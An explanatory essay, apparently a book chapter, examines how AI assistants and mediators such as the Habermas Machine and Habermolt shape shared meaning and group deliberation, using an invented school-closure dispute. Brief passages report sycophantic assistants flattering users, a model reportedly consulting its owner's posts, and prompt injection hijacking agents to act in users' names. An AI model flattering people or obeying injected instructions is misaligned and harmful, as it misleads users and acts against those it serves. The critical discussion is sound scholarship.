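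People can also start avoiding a word. The use of "delve" in scientific abstracts fell markedly after the word became known as a sign of ChatGPT. And someone can pick up a word from an assistant without changing her mind about anything.

### From a habit to a rule

Liapis and Panagopoulos propose that borrowed wording might eventually affect meaning through "recursive semantic normalisation". Models learn from people's language and offer new phrases. People adopt some of these phrases, and institutions keep some in use, so they become part of the language people draw on later. This can happen even if no developer trains a model on the results. A phrase that nobody adopts, or that people use once and drop, has no such effect.

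Small changes can add up. If phrases from an assistant's stable stock replaced 5 per cent of the town's remaining ways of talking about schools each year, they would replace about 40 per cent in ten years (1 − 0.95¹⁰). This assumes that people don't react as they did to "delve". To attribute the change to assistants, researchers would also have to estimate how the town's language would have developed without them.

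Liapis and Panagopoulos give three signs that a frequent phrase has become a norm: people correct those who depart from it, expect one another to use it, or write it into templates and rules. Suppose a council officer asks an assistant to draft a form for comments on school closures, and the form asks about "impact on educational outcomes". After a few years, officials might set aside letters about "the same start" because they don't address outcomes. People would have made this rule at every step, using wording that came from the assistant.

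Liapis and Panagopoulos sort the evidence by how deeply a change would affect meaning. The examples from Mill Lane are invented.

| Level | Possible change at Mill Lane | Evidence that assistants cause such changes |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Residents use assistants' favourite words | Substantial for academic, institutional and spoken English |
| Set phrases and formats | Letters to the council follow one pattern | Early results |
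| Framing and arguments | More letters treat the closure as a budget question | Experiments within single sessions |
| Definitions and distinctions | "The same start" comes to mean equal test results | None yet |
| Norms | Officials set aside letters that use the phrase differently | Nothing systematic |

The evidence on framing includes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote with a model set to favour one side of a debate. Writing with the model changed their arguments and the attitudes they reported afterwards. The theory's central claim, that assistants can change what a community means by its words, is still a hypothesis.

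### Who gets a fair place?

Assistants could also make meanings diverge. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes "ambiguity collapse", in which a term has several legitimate interpretations and a model settles on one, so people skip the discussion in which they would have compared them. Courts, for instance, also settle ambiguities for other people, but they have to give reasons that others can challenge on appeal. A model answers huge numbers of people without any such procedure, and users may treat its answer as final.

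Suppose Mill Lane closes and the other school has 60 places for 75 applicants. Of these children, 45 live near that school and 30 near Mill Lane. Fifteen come from poor families, 5 near the other school and 10 near Mill Lane. Everyone in town wants admissions to be fair, which could mean at least three things. The table shows how many children in each group could expect a place, assuming that the poor families around Mill Lane live no nearer to the other school than their neighbours.

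| Meaning of "fair" | Near the other school (45) | Near Mill Lane (30) | From poor families (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest children first | 45 | 15 | 10 |
| Equal chances in a lottery | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| Poor families first, then a lottery | 35 | 25 | 15 |

A father near Mill Lane asks an assistant what fair admissions would involve, and it describes a lottery. A mother beside the other school asks the same question and is told that children should go to their nearest school. Both then sign a petition for "fair admissions", each assuming that the other wants the same policy. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this kind of miscommunication over the word "equality". A sycophantic assistant with a memory could cause it by giving each parent the interpretation that suits them, but differences between models might be enough to cause it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues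 in which several models applied the written principles that Anthropic uses to train its own models. In 85 per cent of scenarios, the models disagreed about what counted as benefiting humanity.

An assistant could also break up an alliance by making a term precise. Suppose the father and mother campaign together for an extra classroom, under the slogan "Fair places for all". With 15 more places every child gets in, whatever "fair" means, so they don't have to agree on a definition. Then the campaign's secretary asks an assistant to turn the slogan into a policy statement. The assistant defines fairness as priority for the nearest children, and the families around Mill Lane leave the campaign. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this coalition fracture. Their example is "we are the 99%", a slogan loose enough to unite people angry about debt, housing and wages.

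Precision isn't always harmful. If the council refuses to build the classroom, someone will have to write an admissions rule, and the campaigners will discover their disagreement anyway. The town would also have been better off if someone had asked early what the council meant by a "consultation". Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose an interpretation to be useful. They recommend that assistants show several interpretations side by side, with brief reasons for each. In the admissions dispute, an assistant could present all three rules and explain who would gain from each.

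Gur-Arieh and colleagues make a conceptual argument, and the studies they cite point in different directions. Models disagreed about humanity's benefit, but Wang and colleagues found that models asked to give "unbiased" answers consistently ignored differences between groups, although some conceptions of fairness require attention to those differences. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see the same problem in both results, which is that a model's choice replaces discussion among people. The theory is therefore hard to test by comparing models, because it fits both agreement and disagreement. A more informative test would give one group of users a single definition and another group several, then compare how many alternatives each group raises in discussion.

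The evidence of uniform wording doesn't rule out this kind of divergence. Two school admissions policies could share almost every sentence and still differ over whether distance or a lottery decides who gets in. Their embeddings might be nearly identical even though different children would get places.

### Who answers for an assistant's words?

A further question is whether assistants can take part in making common meanings. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that they can't do so as people do. He combines Wittgenstein's idea of a language game with the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of conversation as a kind of scorekeeping. When someone makes a claim, others treat her as committed to it, ask whether she is entitled to it, and hold her responsible if it proves false.

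In Fenoglio's account, only people decide whether an assistant's answers are correct and bear responsibility for using them. If the council's head of finance gives the wrong cost for the roof, residents can make her withdraw the figure, and they will trust her less next time. A user can correct an assistant that gives the same wrong figure, but the assistant has no reputation in the town to lose. Fenoglio thinks a more capable model wouldn't change this, because being answerable is a position within a social practice, not an ability that a test could detect. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such a position.

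This argument is persuasive about responsibility, but it doesn't show that an assistant's words are meaningless. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite Mandelkern and Linzen, who argue that a model's words may refer to things because of the model's place in the community whose language it learned. The word "roof" in an answer could therefore refer to roofs even though the assistant can't be held to the figure. Companies can also answer for their products to some extent, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, but OpenAI made no promise to anyone about a roof at Mill Lane.

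People can also adopt an assistant's words and take responsibility for them. Liapis and Panagopoulos describe a scientist with a half-formed idea who recognises one of a model's suggestions as what she meant. Similarly, the mother whose son uses a wheelchair might ask an assistant for help and settle on "a school he can only half attend". If she uses the phrase at a public meeting and defends it, she is committed to it, and her neighbours can question it or use it themselves. The assistant will then have helped to create a shared meaning, although it is not answerable for it.

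But the audience will probably take the phrase as her own. Liapis and Panagopoulos call this provenance laundering, meaning a model's wording circulates with the credibility of the people who repeat it. If fifty parents used the same suggestion in letters to a ministry, officials might think that fifty people had come up with it independently.

### Repeating what everyone says

A more pessimistic argument draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who described how people usually think and talk as "one" does. He called this anonymous public *das Man*, often translated as "the They". He thought it levelled differences down to the average and encouraged idle talk, in which people pass on what they have heard without really understanding the subject.

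In *The Metaphysics We Train*, Shakeri (2026) draws parallels with the mathematics of language models, which he offers as interpretations, not claims of identity. He compares softmax, the step that turns a model's scores into probabilities that add up to 1, to public opinion, in which everything has to compete on one scale. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. If "river" scores 2 points more than "thief" as the next word, the model is e^(2/*T*) times as likely to choose it, or about 7 times at *T* = 1 and 55 times at *T* = 0.5. Shakeri associates low temperatures with idle talk and very high ones with complete levelling.

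The parallel works better at low temperatures. At a very high temperature, the model would choose "river", "thief" and "spoon" about equally often, producing nonsense rather than what everyone says. Softmax also doesn't determine which words score highest. Typicality bias supports the worry more firmly, because it explains why training would favour conventional answers.

Heidegger was describing people, and residents were repeating "the same start" long before they had assistants. Phrases like this keep their meaning when somebody applies them to a new case, as the mother did for her son. An assistant might suggest the same point if she asked. But in Shakeri's terms, it has nothing at stake in the answer because it lacks care, Heidegger's word for the way things matter to a person.

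### Dictionaries and newspapers

A good reply to both Fenoglio and Shakeri is that a source can support shared meaning without taking part in a conversation. A dictionary can't be held to a promise, and it records average usage, yet it helps people understand one another. Newspapers spread phrases to millions of readers who never meet, and shared meaning has survived them too.

Liapis and Panagopoulos agree that earlier technologies standardised language, but they think assistants differ in important ways. An assistant produces new wording for each user while she is still working out what to say. A handful of companies supply the suggestions, and users can't see how those companies shaped the suggestions. Dictionaries and newspapers, by contrast, have identifiable editors who can be asked to justify an entry or correct a report.

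A printed page is also public, and this difference may matter even more for common meanings. Two residents who quarrel over a definition can open the same dictionary, and each knows what the other will find there. An assistant composes its answer for one person. Another resident who asks the same question can't be sure of getting the same answer, especially if the assistant remembers her earlier conversations.

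Even identical answers wouldn't create a common meaning on their own. Suppose an assistant tells every parent in town, in the same words, that fair admissions mean a lottery, and convinces them all. Taylor would call this convergence, like the residents' unnoticed agreement against the closure. The definition would start to become a common meaning if someone used it at a public meeting and others took it up or disputed it. The private chats could prepare parents for that discussion.

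### Could assistants restore a shared set of facts?

Uniformity looks much better when the question is factual. Feeds can give residents different stories, and Habermas feared that citizens would lose any common standard for checking them. ChatGPT alone reaches far more people than any newspaper, so assistants that gave everyone the same accurate answer about the roof, the register and the number of pupils might restore some of that common ground.

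People seem willing to accept facts from an AI, judging by Costello and colleagues' experiment on conspiracy theories and the ratings that Li and Bakker's AI-written notes received across the political spectrum. Neither study tested whether people who consult assistants separately end up relying on the same facts, so the hope that they will is plausible but unproven.

The effect also depends on who controls the assistants. According to press reports that Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite, xAI's model Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive topics. If rival assistants reflected their owners' views, people who trusted different ones could end up further apart. If everyone used the same assistant, its errors would be harder to catch. If five neighbours look up the cost of the roof in five independent sources, each with a 10 per cent chance of being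 wrong, the chance that all five get a wrong figure is 1 in 100,000. If they all receive one answer from an assistant with the same error rate, the chance is 1 in 10, and they see no conflicting figures that might prompt them to check.

The case for a common source is weaker for questions of interpretation than for questions of fact. Some lawyers argue that language models could identify the ordinary meaning of a law's words more consistently than judges who choose among dictionaries. In an American insurance case, Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that the model's answer varied between yes and no depending on the prompt. They add that even a consistent answer would leave out the competing meanings on which the case depended.

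The town can use an assistant safely for facts that people can check elsewhere. If the assistant tells the father that the council still owns the playing field and points him to the property register, he can bring the entry to the next meeting, where the woman opposite the school can read it herself. If it tells him that a lottery is fair, he has no record to show her and will have to persuade her.

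## Assistants as mediators in group deliberation

So far each resident has consulted an assistant alone, but a language model could also work for a whole group by collecting everyone's views in private and drafting a statement that all of them might accept. Human mediators call their private meetings with each party caucuses. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described the Habermas Machine, a caucus mediator they built mostly at Google DeepMind.

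### From opinions to a group statement

In the experiments, groups of about five people considered British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure for each question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts sixteen possible group statements.
3. A smaller model, the reward model, predicts how each person would rank the drafts.
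4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The participants rank these themselves, and the same rule selects the group's favourite.
6. Each person privately criticises the favourite. The system drafts revised statements in the same way, and the participants rank those too.

An assistant's reward model usually scores an answer without information about who will read it. Tessler and colleagues trained a reward model on earlier participants' rankings that also uses a person's written opinion as input, so the same draft can score high for one participant and low for another.

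### Three people and three drafts

Suppose the father, the woman opposite the school and a mother who favours a merger have written their opinions. The system has produced three drafts, and the reward model predicts these rankings:

| Draft | Father | Woman opposite | Mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Keep Mill Lane open and repair the roof | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B: Merge the schools, with a free bus and a ban on building on the field | 2nd | 1st | 2nd |
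| C: Merge the schools and spend the savings on teachers | 3rd | 3rd | 1st |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The system uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. B wins because it beats both other drafts by two to one. The woman and the mother prefer it to A, and the woman and the father prefer it to C.

Majorities can also form a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then compares chains of majorities, each as strong as its smallest majority, and ranks X above Y if the strongest chain from X to Y is stronger than the strongest chain from Y to X. Among three people, every majority in a circle is two to one, so the result would be a tie. The method also stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote, which is useful when one model has written all sixteen.

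The outcome depends on how accurate the predictions are. If the reward model wrongly predicts that the woman prefers A to B, A beats both other drafts and wins. The participants' own ranking can correct this only if B is among the drafts they see. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, a follow-up without new experiments, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn that such models may predict less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. They suggest letting participants inspect and correct the predictions.

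### Compared with human mediators

The 2024 study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, 75 groups of six each had a randomly chosen member act as mediator. The mediators received instructions and were promised a bonus for every statement their group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the mediators', but participants' stronger endorsement of them held after the researchers adjusted for length. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

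This is a modest lead over amateurs, and we can infer little from it about professional mediators. The comparison also left out the criticism stage. In other experiments, participants preferred the statement the machine revised after criticism to the original in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. To check whether people simply liked the version they had worked on longer, Tessler and colleagues ran a further test in which only some revisions used the criticisms. Participants preferred those revisions.

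### How far groups moved

To measure agreement, the researchers subtracted the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group of five split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points, and one split three to two scores 20. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person changing sides can move a group of five by 40 points, so the average rise equals about one such change in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the share of discussions ending with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Participants reported no change of view in 60 per cent of discussions.

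In an exploratory analysis, opinions converged to a similar extent when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may account for more of the convergence than the AI mediator does.

To measure how much weight the statements gave to minority opinions, the researchers used embeddings to place each opinion and statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". On average, the minority made up 29 per cent of a divided group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. The revised statements therefore gave the minority slightly more weight than its share of the group, while participants' own views moved on balance towards the majority.

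The line records which side a statement leans towards, but not the reasons it gives. A parent who wants to keep Mill Lane because her disabled son has friends there would count as part of the majority, even if the statement mentioned only the roof.

### A virtual citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly brings together randomly selected residents to discuss a public question. Most participants in the study came from an online research platform, but for its citizens' assembly a specialist organisation recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and social position. They met online for three one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and considered nine questions in small groups.

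Agreement rose again. On five of the nine questions, opinion also shifted in the same direction across the groups, though the evidence was weak for three of them. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that bias in the machine's statements had caused the shifts.

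This assembly did not hear from experts first, as a real one normally would. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes in a sample system card for the Habermas Machine that it doesn't inform participants. The machine also can't check facts. If everyone in a group wrongly believed that the council had sold the playing field, it could write a clear and popular statement condemning the sale.

### Would Habermas recognise it?

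Tessler and colleagues credit Habermas with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree. Habermas did think that arguing commits people to seeking answers others could accept, but in 2022 he called consensus in the public sphere unattainable. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a related objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus, and that the right kind of discussion requires some existing consensus.

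A larger difficulty with the procedure itself is that people respond only to a text, whereas communicative action takes place between people. When the father criticises a draft, the woman doesn't read his criticism and can't answer it. Nobody has asserted the statement, even if it begins "We believe", so nobody has to defend it. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that this confines people to a private space where they only produce and evaluate opinions, and that the design puts too much value on agreement.

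People can also endorse the same statement for entirely different reasons. The father might accept draft B for the bus, the woman for the protected field and the mother for the merger. If the council later offers a new park in exchange for building on the field, the woman will feel betrayed, and the other two may not understand why, because they never learned from the statement what the field meant to her.

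The researchers reasonably reply that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of a "settled disagreement" without sharing every view in it. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues borrow a sense of "common ground" from linguistics, meaning what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it. A statement could then say that the town agrees every child deserves the same start but disagrees about whether this requires two schools. That would be more useful than the slogan alone, which a bridging-based ranking might favour. The system can produce such a statement if enough people would endorse it, but it has no separate reward for describing a disagreement accurately.

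The writer Dan Davies, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, adds that the second draft shows people why the other side disagreed with them. Participants' reports give this some support, since they often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported feeling unwanted pressure. Writing privately may also let people say things they would not say in front of neighbours but, according to the 2026 paper, they may lose the trust and empathy that can grow when people meet.

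In the 2024 study's unmediated comparison, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions but couldn't question or reply to them, and agreement did not rise. The result shows that mediation brought people closer together than silent reading did, but not whether conversation would have worked better. The machine seems most useful for drafting a text that people then take to a meeting, where the woman can explain why she cares about the field.

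### Helping people talk to each other

Other systems help people talk directly to each other. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages during divisive online political conversations. Users could accept, change or ignore its suggestions. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither person's policy positions changed.

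This assistant brought nobody closer to agreement, so it would fail by the Habermas Machine's measure. It did well by Mouffe's standard because it made people more willing to treat opponents as legitimate. Each person also still had to answer to a partner who could reply, although the partner may have been responding partly to the assistant's wording.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) describes a more recent experiment, in which Americans held live group chats in four three-minute rounds and could change groups after each round. Some received AI suggestions for their messages. The paper reports that such help can reduce people's tendency to sort themselves into groups by opinion. If this held in a town, residents would have more chances to hear objections, but three-minute chats between anonymous strangers are a poor guide to how neighbours who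 have quarrelled for months would behave.

*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which learning that AI would facilitate a deliberation made people less willing to join, especially if they already distrusted AI. If they stay away, a mediator could treat every participant fairly and still produce an unrepresentative result. The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues leaves open whether people would deliberate in good faith when real political decisions depended on it, since a participant could exaggerate her opinion to pull the statement towards her own view.

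### Sending an agent to the meeting

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents do most of the discussing for their users. Each user's agent interviews them, keeps written notes on their views and can join debates without them. The agents write opinions, propose statements and rank one another's proposals, and the Schulze method again picks the winner. By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

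Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 opinions began with "Technical safety governance is". Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Longer notes did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive, and opinions from agents running on outside systems were just as similar. The agents may have been filling gaps in their notes with typical language-model output.

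Users can correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have checked what their agents submitted. The winning statements were also vague. Two AI judges gave them average scores of 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for how easily someone could act on them, where 2 meant that a statement gave a direction but no specifics.

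*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) gives another reason for caution in its title. If agents settled the future of Mill Lane this way, the town might appear to agree on a statement few residents had read. The father would have learned nothing about the playing field, and his agent's notes would not help him explain the result to anyone.

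### Agents instead of feeds

Agents could also choose what people read. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes using agents to replace recommender systems that learn from behaviour. A user would tell her agent in ordinary language what she wanted. The agent would search sites across the web and rank what it found by how well it matched her stated goals. She could ask why it had chosen an item and correct its description of her preferences.

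The woman opposite the school could ask an agent for every council decision about Mill Lane and the best argument against her view, without insults. No pattern of likes and replies expresses that request clearly. Lazar and colleagues argue that such agents would need far less surveillance than current feeds and would weaken the large platforms, whose advantage comes from holding their users' behavioural data. They make this case in a position paper and accept that only working prototypes can test the idea.

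They think the danger of filter bubbles is exaggerated and expect it to remain so, because most people don't limit themselves to one side now and users can ask agents for variety. But when Milli and colleagues ranked Twitter posts by what people said they wanted, users saw fewer posts from political opponents. The *Habermolt* figures also give reason to doubt that people would often correct an agent that had misunderstood them.

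Even a well-instructed agent would choose for only one person. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that social media lets people see one another's tastes, and that agents could turn it into a "ghost town". They think this depends on design. An agent could, for instance, tell the woman which stories her neighbours were following, but only if the neighbours' agents shared that information.

### Who controls the agent?

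If a few companies supplied the agents, power over attention might only move from one set of firms to another. Lazar and colleagues recognise this danger and say agents could allow finer control over people's lives than platforms do. They hope that openly available models, cheaper computing and regulation will together let people run agents on their own devices. That could give users real independence, but most people may still prefer the agent that comes with their phone.

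Outsiders might also take control of an agent through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads and follows. Lazar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no language model system was immune, but considered the threat not clearly worse than the present situation. This assessment seems too relaxed for agents that can act. A manipulated feed can show the father a false story about the council, but a hijacked agent could also send the council a comment in his name.

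Who controls an AI mediator matters because the same technology that looks for a statement a group will accept can also be used to persuade people of a conclusion chosen in advance. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved people's views on British policies further than elite debaters did, although most of the effect had faded when they asked again five to ten months later. They warn that suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

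A mediator's owner can influence the result just by choosing the question. If the council asked residents "How should we merge the two schools?", most of the drafts would probably assume a merger. Residents could object in their criticisms, but even a voting rule that counts their preferences fairly can choose only among the drafts it receives.
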